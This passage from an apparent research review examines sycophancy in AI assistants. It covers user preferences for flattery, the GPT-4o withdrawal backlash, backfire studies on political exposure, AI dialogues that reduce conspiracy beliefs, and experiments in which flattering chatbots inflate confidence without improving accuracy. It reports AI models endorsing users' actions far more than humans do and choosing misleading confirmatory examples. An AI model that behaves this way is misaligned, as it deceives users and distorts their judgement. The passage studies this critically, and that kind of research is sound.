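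Another possible explanation is the amount of flattery. The baseline chatbot in the experiment was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning. In the more sycophantic version, 77% did. The experiment therefore compared two levels of sycophancy, with no version that was neutral or argued with the user, while the studies of personal problems mostly compared chatbots that agreed with ones that didn't.

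| Experiment | Subject | What people could compare or received | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study | A personal situation | Affirming, neutral and challenging | Affirming, 54.6% |
| Hall and Hart | A relationship problem | Validating, ordinary and challenging | Validating, with ordinary close behind |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Thirty mostly economic decisions | Fairly agreeable and very agreeable | Fairly agreeable, by a small margin |

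The results fit a pattern in which people dislike getting no agreement, like a moderate amount, and get nothing from more. Hall and Hart's study is the most telling, since people discussing a personal problem enjoyed the ordinary chatbot about as much as the validating one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level beyond which more agreement would not please them more. They compared their baseline with 54 other models from eight companies and found its slant fairly typical of the market.

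Goedecke, a software engineer, made a similar argument about heavy flattery in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, a blog post about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. He thinks users complained because the flattery was so heavy that they noticed it, not because they objected to sycophancy itself. He adds that the engineers who complained about it on Twitter were not typical users, and that many others may have loved it. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with the experiments that flattery has to be believable to please.

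The amount of flattery probably explains more of the conflict between these findings than the topic does, because it also explains Hall and Hart's result. But a majority chose Ibrahim and colleagues' assistant for personal problems even though it was obviously sycophantic, so people may tolerate more flattery there than when they are estimating taxes. To settle this, researchers would need to let people choose among assistants ranging from argumentative to gushing on both kinds of topic.

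Given this pattern, a company has little to gain from making an assistant more flattering than today's. It may still lose some goodwill by making one less flattering, at least among people who ask for advice about their lives.

### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without asking users, and the reaction was loud. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5.

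Many of the protesters wrote as if they had lost someone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Others had more practical complaints. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that GPT-5 replaced the menu of models with automatic switching, which broke some people's working routines, and that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) also reported complaints about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter usage limits.

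OpenAI backed down within days. It first promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, then returned it to the menu for all paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal and more control over the chatbot's personality. Futurism's *To the Curb* also quotes him as saying that GPT-5 would become warmer, though "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

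OpenAI kept the restored GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, this time giving users 15 days' notice. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's conversational style. A small group protested again, asking to keep a model that OpenAI had already replaced several times. Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast with Altman, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more.

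The first protest is poor evidence that some users were hooked on sycophancy, though Futurism read it that way and may be right about some of them. People lost a familiar personality, a menu, long answers and a working routine all at once and without warning. A company that replaced a blunt but well-loved assistant overnight would get angry messages too. The protesters were also self-selected, and nobody knows how many users were content with GPT-5 and said nothing.

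In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2, a later version of the model that had prompted the protests. People who did not know which model they were using found GPT-5.2 more useful, by 0.18 points, and more enjoyable, by 0.12, and were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. These were three-minute chats about economic decisions, whereas the protesters had confided in GPT-4o for months, so the result does not prove them wrong about what they had lost. It suggests that much of what they missed had developed over time and would not appear in a first conversation.

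### Warmth without agreement

Users complained mostly that GPT-5 was cold, which is different from complaining that it disagreed with them. Suppose a user believes that running ruins the knees. An assistant could disagree warmly by replying, "It's a very common worry, and it makes sense to be careful with your knees, but running doesn't seem to damage healthy ones." It could also agree coldly by replying, "Correct. Stop running." If users mainly want warmth, a developer can keep it and still have the assistant correct them.

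Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study gives some reason to think that agreement itself appeals to users, because the three assistants shared the same instructions on tone. But the study doesn't fully separate the two. The researchers used a second pass to strip validating and affirming language from the neutral assistant's responses, which might well have removed sentences like "that sounds really painful." An assistant can express that sympathy without taking the user's side, so people who said the sycophantic assistant understood them best could have been responding partly to the sympathy.

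Cheng et al. varied tone and endorsement separately. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, a sycophantic chatbot influenced people's judgement of a conflict because it endorsed what they had done, and a warmer, more informal tone made no difference to the strength of that influence. This is helpful for safety, because an assistant can sound friendly without misleading anyone. The finding doesn't show whether tone or endorsement makes people come back, because influencing people's judgement is different from being liked by them.

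Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate in training. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ibrahim and two of the same colleagues trained models to be warmer, and those models made more factual errors and agreed more with false beliefs. Models trained in the same way to be colder kept their accuracy, so the warmth training seems to have been responsible. Ibrahim said in PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* that the lesson is not that "warmth is bad", and addressed the finding mainly to the people who build these systems. A company in OpenAI's position could therefore unintentionally make a model more sycophantic by making it friendlier after a protest. Developers who make an assistant warmer should check that it still corrects people.

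### Who wants to be challenged, and for how long

Users of AI assistants seem to divide much as Munson and Resnick's news readers did, into challenge-averse and diversity-seeking groups. Most people in the choice study wanted the assistant that agreed with them, while a substantial minority wanted one that was neutral or disagreed, for understandable reasons. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes a similar split in everyday use. Some users enjoy the flattery, and others find it fake or manipulative, some of whom set their chatbots to be more direct.

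But each participant in the choice study made only one choice about one situation, so the experiments do not show that these are two kinds of people. The same person might want sympathy after a break-up and hard criticism of a job application. If so, a setting that a user chooses once would suit them only some of the time, and an assistant would do better to work out what each conversation is for. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to choose again a week later with a different problem.

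It is also unclear how to identify people who want to be challenged. In the three-week trial, the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI advice did not significantly change the main effects of the sycophantic assistant. These tests concern who was affected by the assistant, not who would choose it, but they give designers no obvious way to sort users in advance. Munson and colleagues also could not predict who would respond to their reading-balance extension.

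Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that giving users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, because many will choose the sycophantic one. That seems right for the choice they tested, but their participants chose between unlabelled models and weren't told that one was built to agree with everything they said. People often enjoy a compliment less when they learn that everyone gets the same one. The researchers suggest testing whether disclosing an assistant's style, or warning users about its effects, would change what people choose.

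One-off choices are even weaker evidence about long-term use. A person who has just finished a conversation knows how it felt but not yet whether the advice was good. Someone who accepted the sycophantic assistant's view of an argument and ended a friendship might think less of the assistant a year later, or might never connect the two. Someone who resented a correction about their knees might be grateful for it after a summer of running without pain. The three-week trial shows that agreement does not quickly become tiresome, at least among people paid to continue. It cannot show whether trust in a more critical adviser would grow, because three weeks is too short for most advice to prove right or wrong, and participants could not switch to another assistant.

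In a better test, people would be free to switch between assistants for several months, would not be paid to stay with one, and would rate the assistants again after learning how things turned out. Companies that run assistants could do this far more easily than universities, since they see who leaves and who returns.

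## Whether exposure to opposing views changes beliefs

Users may tolerate some disagreement, but a developer also needs to know whether it helps them. The worst possibility is backfire, in which people shown evidence or an argument change their beliefs in the opposite direction. If backfire were common, correcting users would annoy them and leave them more mistaken, so an assistant would do better to say nothing.

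Most of the tests use political news. Some measure people's opinions on questions such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Others measure factual beliefs, or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. An experiment can change one of these without changing the others.

### Following accounts from the other side

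The best-known sign of backfire outside the laboratory comes from a Twitter experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random part of the group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side, which the researchers did not reveal in advance. People could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

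Before and after the month, participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements, and their ratings placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance.

The paper also gives much larger estimates, up to 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every question about the tweets. Most of the increase comes from how the estimates are calculated, so it is weak evidence that reading more of the liberal tweets made people more conservative. The calculation takes the average difference among everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, and attributes all of it to the people who complied. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans with an offer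 met the strictest standard, so a small average difference becomes a large one per person.

Bail and colleagues could not identify why the Republicans moved. Following the account may simply have made them think about politics more. The account also shared messages only from prominent people and organisations, and political elites are more polarized than ordinary voters. The experiment was not designed to correct factual mistakes, so a Republican could read Democratic politicians' tweets for a month and learn how those politicians talk without seeing evidence against any of his or her own mistaken beliefs.

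### Subscribing to an outlet or switching channels

News outlets seem to affect people differently from politicians' tweets. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly varied the news people saw on Facebook. This changed which news sites they visited, and those who saw news from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party. Levy found no evidence that their political opinions changed. Facebook's algorithm was also less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them.

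The evidence that hostility falls is mixed. *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) compares Levy's experiment with a similar one by Guess and colleagues, which changed neither people's feelings nor their opinions.

Television allowed a much larger change in what people watched. For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid some regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN during September 2020. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, describes the study's 763 participants as overwhelmingly conservative and politically engaged, with an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. Before the experiment they had watched less than 30 minutes of CNN a month, according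 to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). The 304 participants who were offered payment watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and the researchers used weekly quizzes to check that they were watching.

Compared with the others, these viewers were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more likely to support voting by mail. They were also more critical of Donald Trump, and more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake he made. So they accepted some of what CNN reported, but they did not become liberals, like CNN better or trust Joe Biden more. Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly moved.

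Broockman and Kalla attribute the change to what they call "partisan coverage filtering", in which each channel leaves out facts that would embarrass its own side. Fox had said little about how much higher coronavirus infection rates were in the United States than in other countries, so CNN's coverage gave Fox viewers new information. This is more hopeful than if they had already heard the evidence and rejected it.

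Two months after the experiment, the changes had faded, and most participants had gone back to Fox. It isn't clear whether they forgot what they had learned or Fox persuaded them back. The payments also make it hard to say how many Fox viewers would watch CNN by choice.

The longest of these trials took place in Türkiye, where Bowles and colleagues recruited 4,720 people in 2021 and 2022. For seven months, most participants followed a news outlet from the other political side on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app, and could earn rewards in a monthly quiz. Opponents of the government who followed pro-government outlets became 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, while government supporters who followed opposition outlets became 6 points less likely to say so. A year later, only the effects of the pro-government outlets on attitudes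 to the parties remained.

After four months, the people with pro-government outlets had become somewhat more negative about the ruling party, and they moved towards it only later. A trial that ended then would have shown a backfire. Affective polarization had fallen by the fourth month but returned by the seventh. Studies lasting one month on Twitter, or even three on Facebook, may therefore give a misleading picture of where people end up.

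The Turkish experiment also illustrates that people can move towards the other side without moving towards the truth. Among people with weaker party loyalties, the pro-government outlets reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations. An experimenter who measured only whether people became less one-sided would count this trial as a success.

### Removing agreement from the feed

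A platform can show people less from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested this on 23,377 American Facebook users around the 2020 election. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, took part, but the company had no power to block the results. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half the participants, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, a cut of about a third.

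None of the eight main measures of attitude, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. None of the 272 estimates of the change's effect on particular groups, such as people with extreme politics or little political knowledge, was significant.

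This is strong evidence that showing people less from their own side does little to change their politics within three months. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of opposing arguments, because few such arguments replaced the posts that Facebook pushed down. The share of posts from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose more. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, each person saw about 16 more posts a day from the other side's sources. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political, so perhaps one of those 16 posts was about politics.

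Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to any given post from the other side. They did not spend significantly less time on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues warn that increasing like-minded content might polarize people even though reducing it does not have the opposite effect. They tested a reduction rather than an increase for ethical reasons.

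### Slanting the recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments that tested the effect of increased slant on 8,883 people using a copy of YouTube. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A balanced system offered two videos that agreed with the last one and two that opposed it, while a slanted system offered three that agreed and one that opposed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

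The slanted system led people to watch more videos from their own side, by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but their opinions hardly changed. Among people who already leaned clearly one way, the only significant change was in one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme, which also had no substantial effect.

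The opening video had more influence than the recommendations. The researchers randomly gave moderates either a liberal or a conservative one, and it shifted their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect from a change in recommendations. So the videos could persuade people, but the slanted and balanced lists of recommendations differed by only one video in four, and many participants would not have picked that video anyway.

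*Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* reports less reassuring results from experiments with working news recommenders in Germany (1,786 people) and the United States (1,306). In both countries, a recommender that favoured people's own politics made moderates' opinions more polarized, but not their feelings towards the other side. In the German experiment, a balanced recommender reduced affective polarization among moderates compared with a random selection of news, but increased it among people with extreme politics. This is a reason not to give everyone the same mix, though the finding concerns hostility and does not show that balanced news made anyone's beliefs less accurate.

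### The argument over backfire

The fear that corrections backfire became well known largely through an experiment on the Iraq war by political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, published in 2010. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes how participants read a mock news story with a real quotation from President Bush, implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Some versions added a correction from an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than those who did not.

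Nyhan and Reifler ran that test in 2005. When they repeated it in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives too, as *Processing political misinformation* notes. They suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war. That is possible, but it means that even the best-known example of backfire depended on when people were tested. *Processing political misinformation* reports two further experiments, in which people believed false claims less after an explanation than before it.

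Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on many topics. Poynter (2016) reported on an early version of their work, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, in which only the Iraq weapons correction backfired. Their 2017 paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. They concluded that none of their corrections could trigger backfire, even though they had chosen polarized issues where they most expected it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

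Some earlier findings of backfire may have been measurement errors. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises a critique by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who pointed out that most studies that found backfire measured belief with a single question. Answers to one question vary from day to day, and in a small group this variation can look like a change of mind. Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly.

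Backfire can still happen with other kinds of message. *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts* covers messages about how other people behave, in this case whether they wore masks during the pandemic. A message about Trump supporters backfired among Democrats. Such a message contains no evidence about whether masks work, but knowing what their opponents do may give people a reason to do something else.

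The Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues resembles this kind of result more than it resembles failed corrections, because its participants also mostly learned what the other side's leaders were saying. Bail and colleagues had predicted that backfire would be more likely among conservatives, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as luck. But the backfire appeared in one party, at one time, and no comparable shift appeared when Fox viewers watched CNN or when Levy's participants saw opposing news. Backfire seems a real possibility when people see streams of partisan messages from politicians, but the experiment is weak evidence about corrections.

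A correction that does not backfire may still leave much of the false belief in place. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes a well-documented tendency, known as the continued influence effect, for people to keep using misinformation in their reasoning after it has been corrected. The user who believes that running ruins the knees might accept the physiotherapist's evidence and still advise a friend to take up swimming instead of running. This problem is probably more common than backfire, and harder for developers to notice because the user seems to agree.

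### Why the changes are small

Exposure to opposing views seldom hardens people's views, but it also seldom changes their politics much, partly because most experiments changed very little of what people saw. The table compares how much each one changed. The Facebook figure is the rough estimate above, and the CNN figure assumes that people spread their viewing evenly over weeknights.

| Experiment | Main change in what people saw | Duration | What moved |
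|---|---|---|---|
| *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* | One recommended video in four | 23 minutes | Almost nothing |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from their own side, and perhaps one extra political post a day from the other | 3 months | Nothing measurable |
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing retweets a day | 1 month | Republicans' opinions, away from the tweets |
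| Broockman and Kalla | About 70 minutes of CNN each weeknight | 4 weeks | Beliefs about the news and views of Trump, for less than two months |
| Bowles and colleagues | An opposing outlet on social media, with weekly headlines and quizzes | 7 months | Views of the parties and voting intentions |

The two smallest changes in exposure had the least effect. The CNN experiment, which made by far the most intensive change, shifted a range of specific beliefs among people with firm views. This is only a loose pattern, since the experiments also differed in country, topic and medium. The Twitter result shows that a moderate amount of exposure to opposing views can push people further from them.

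Strong opinions are another likely reason. The opening videos shifted moderates' opinions, and slanted news in Germany and the United States polarized moderates in particular. In Türkiye, too, committed partisans generally changed less than others. But they also consumed less of the outlet they had agreed to follow, and a more tentative analysis suggests that those who did consume it were persuaded about as much as anyone else. Strong views may therefore protect people from persuasion mainly by keeping them away from opposing arguments. If so, they protect users of assistants less, because those users cannot easily skip an objection.

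How long a change lasts also affects what an experiment finds. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had people spend a few minutes reading or watching partisan items about legalising marijuana or breaking up technology companies. Surprisingly, some of the effects on opinion were still there a week later. The researchers also wanted to know whether repeated items add up to a larger effect, as they might for someone who watches the same channel every night, but concluded that an experiment able to answer this would need an unrealistic number of participants. Such trials therefore can't show what ten years of a one-sided feed, or of corrections, would do.

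Finally, a real effect can be too small to detect. The YouTube-style experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the data were compatible with an effect of 0.04, the average change if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. That might matter in a close election. The Facebook experiment had a large enough sample that it would probably have detected an effect on affective polarization or extremity as large as the smallest estimate from the Twitter experiment.

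### Learning without changing sides

A person can learn a fact without changing their politics, so people may have learned something even in an experiment that finds no effect on polarization. The Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month came to believe that the Trump campaign was taking few precautions against the coronavirus at its rallies, but they remained firmly conservative. Someone who checked only whether they had moved to the left would have concluded that CNN had almost no effect. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also reports learning, in a field experiment where using Facebook increased people's political knowledge, although many observers blame the site for making its users worse informed.

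The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues limits this argument, because belief in false claims was among the outcomes it did not change. But its participants received no corrections. They saw less from their own side, and the share of what they saw that came from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Seeing fewer posts from such sources gives someone who already believes a false story no reason to stop believing it.

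Beliefs about matters of fact seem to change more easily than political loyalties, especially when little depends on them. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, a single slanted search changed loosely held beliefs about caffeine much more than most of the political trials changed opinions. A belief about one's own knees probably falls somewhere in between. It isn't tied to a political party, but someone who gave up running ten years ago because of it has a reason to defend it.

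An assistant should usually aim to correct users' factual beliefs. For the user with the knee worry, the correction works if they learn that running doesn't seem to damage healthy knees, even if they then decide to go swimming because they like it. A developer who measures changes in users' behaviour or general outlook will underestimate what corrections achieve.

### When the claim is the user's own

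This research gives developers little reason to fear that correcting a false belief will strengthen it. In the fact-checking experiments, which are the closest comparison, people mostly moved towards the evidence, including on topics where their party had an interest in the false claim. Backfire is rare, so an assistant that stays silent to avoid it would probably miss a chance to make the user's beliefs more accurate.

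But the false statements in those experiments came from politicians, so participants could accept that a senator had got the crime figures wrong without admitting a mistake of their own. A user who has just written "running ruins the knees, so I've told my sister to stop" would have to admit one to accept a correction. None of the experiments above tested that situation, so they can't show whether embarrassment would make users resist evidence they would otherwise accept.

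The difference could also favour the assistant, which can respond to the user's own reasons. If a user believes that running damages the knees because a friend needed a knee operation, the assistant can explain why one operation does not show that running caused the damage. Only experiments with actual conversations can show whether this advantage outweighs the embarrassment.

A single correction may not last. The Fox viewers went back to a channel that repeated the earlier version of events, and a user may likewise go back to friends who all blame their knee trouble on running. An assistant could mention the evidence again when the user asks for a training plan a month later, but only because it matters to the plan. A user who gets the same lecture in every conversation will probably stop bringing up their knees.

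A good test would therefore wait several weeks and then use more than one question to measure the specific belief that the assistant corrected. It should also ask users to apply the belief, for example by advising a friend who wants to start running. Users who accepted the correction in the conversation but still warn the friend about their knees have not really changed their belief.

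## What agreeing and challenging assistants do to users' judgement

The fact-checking experiments did not test what happens when the false claim is the user's own. Experiments with real conversations show that a correction can work even then, including on beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could almost never change. Other experiments show that an agreeable assistant can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The effect of ordinary assistants is less clear, because they agree too readily but also tell people things they did not know.

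### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that general rebuttals fail to persuade people who believe in conspiracies because they may not address each person's particular reasons. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and their reasons for believing it differ. Influential theories instead hold that people believe in conspiracies because the beliefs meet psychological needs, such as a need for control or certainty, in which case facts should do little to change their minds.

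The researchers tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a single statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The person then had a three-round conversation with the model, which lasted about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model received the person's reasons and rating, and instructions to talk the person out of the belief. The control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

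In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. People in the treatment groups lost about a fifth of their original belief. In the first experiment, 27% of them finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most people therefore still leaned towards the theory, but less firmly.

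The change lasted. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their average belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not answer, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, although the conversations had not been about them.

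The conversations also worked on politically charged theories, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points). They worked less well on people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, with an effect of 5.8 points and a margin of error almost as large. So having a stake in a belief seems to weaken a correction without cancelling it. This is encouraging for the user who believes that running ruins the knees, but that case may differ because a theory about a rigged election does not usually involve anything the believer has done.

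### Facts, tailoring or tone

*Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of a persuasive AI dialogue on 1,297 people to find out which parts of it changed their minds. The dialogue still persuaded people when they knew the AI wanted to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate the AI, when the conversation was brief, and when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

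Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, in an experiment with 955 people, that the dialogues still worked when people took the AI for a human. The method also isn't limited to recent or obscure beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success with ideas that have circulated for centuries.

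Politeness does not seem to be essential either. Rand told the NZ Herald that he and his colleagues had tried a version that corrected people "without the niceties", and that it worked just as well at changing what people believed. A blunt assistant may still lose users, though. If tone makes little difference to persuasion, a developer can keep an assistant friendly without making its corrections less effective.

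The evidence that tailoring matters is weaker than the evidence that facts matter. In the two main experiments, everyone in the treatment groups had a conversation tailored to their own reasons, so the results do not show how well a good general fact sheet would have worked. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs", which is plausible.

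The researchers also warned that others could use the same technology to talk people into conspiracy theories. An assistant that can build a case around a user's own reasons can also build one for a false claim, so these results are encouraging only if the assistant is right.

### How often assistants take the user's side

In ordinary use, assistants are more likely to support users than to argue with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. The models answered three sets of prompts:

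- 3,027 requests for advice, which the researchers paired with answers from Reddit users or professional columnists
- 2,000 Reddit posts about a conflict in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about questionable actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

The 49% is a gap in percentage points, so "49% more often" understates the difference. On the requests for advice, the human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time. A table in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives rates of 77% to 94% for the models, with an average of about 87%. That average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

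The number 49 seems to be an average of the results for the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47. Only the first is a meaningful comparison between models and humans. The human rate on the Reddit conflicts is zero because the researchers picked posts where the community had blamed the writer. The paper gives only the models' rate for the questionable actions.

These rates also exclude answers that did not explicitly take a side, which were the majority. Across all answers to the requests for advice, about 12% of human answers and 39% of GPT-5's openly endorsed the action. Two of the smaller models did so no more often than humans. Most models were still much more approving than people, but users would see open endorsement in far fewer than 87% of answers. Endorsement of questionable actions also varied widely, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. All 11 models date from August 2025 or earlier,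 so the exact rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got supportive replies differed from those who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

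| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| A real conflict, discussed live | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people knew much more about it than they could learn from one paragraph. But a one-point difference on a seven-point scale is still large for one short conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

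People trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also did not seem to notice the slant. After the live conversations, 7% of people who talked to the supportive chatbot described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one.

The weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot. For the live conversations, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.04 points could therefore mean that support made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

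Feeling less in the right also doesn't always mean that a user's judgement has improved. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, and nobody established who was at fault. A chatbot that blamed every user would have led many of them to apologise, including some who had done nothing wrong.

The content of the chatbots' replies may be more useful to a developer than the ratings. The supportive chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so far more often. An assistant could ask how the sibling felt about the party without condemning the user. No one has tested whether this would work as well as open criticism.

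### Political opinions and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues looked at politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Batista and Griffiths summarise the results in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). After brief conversations with a sycophantic AI, people held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average".

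Conlon and Schwardmann studied four highly polarized political issues and found that standard models had no effect, while models built to flatter or to argue sometimes shifted people's attitudes. The title could therefore give the false impression that any popular chatbot has these effects. The effect on self-image may also depend on the setting, since Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial found no significant change in how people rated themselves against others.

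### True examples that teach nothing

Batista and Griffiths' experiment shows how an assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which a person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "the numbers go up by two". A second example like 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, but it cannot reveal the mistake because it fits both the guess and the real rule. An example like 2-8-14 would reveal it, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

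The 557 participants each did three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round, they stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences. In the first three versions below, every sequence was meant to follow the real rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
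|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default GPT-5.1 did about as badly as people using a chatbot told to confirm whatever they guessed. Nearly everyone who used GPT-5.1 missed the rule, yet on average they became more confident. In a fifth version, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. So the main problem seems to have been the choice of examples rather than the compliments.

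Contradicting people lowered their confidence, but the difference in how often people discovered the rule with the contradicting and confirming chatbots could easily be chance. People shown random sequences discovered it more often, probably because a random sequence can rule out several wrong guesses at once. For example, 10-4-16 shows that the numbers don't have to go up by two, or go up at all. About 70% of people in that group still missed the rule, but their uncertainty was justified.

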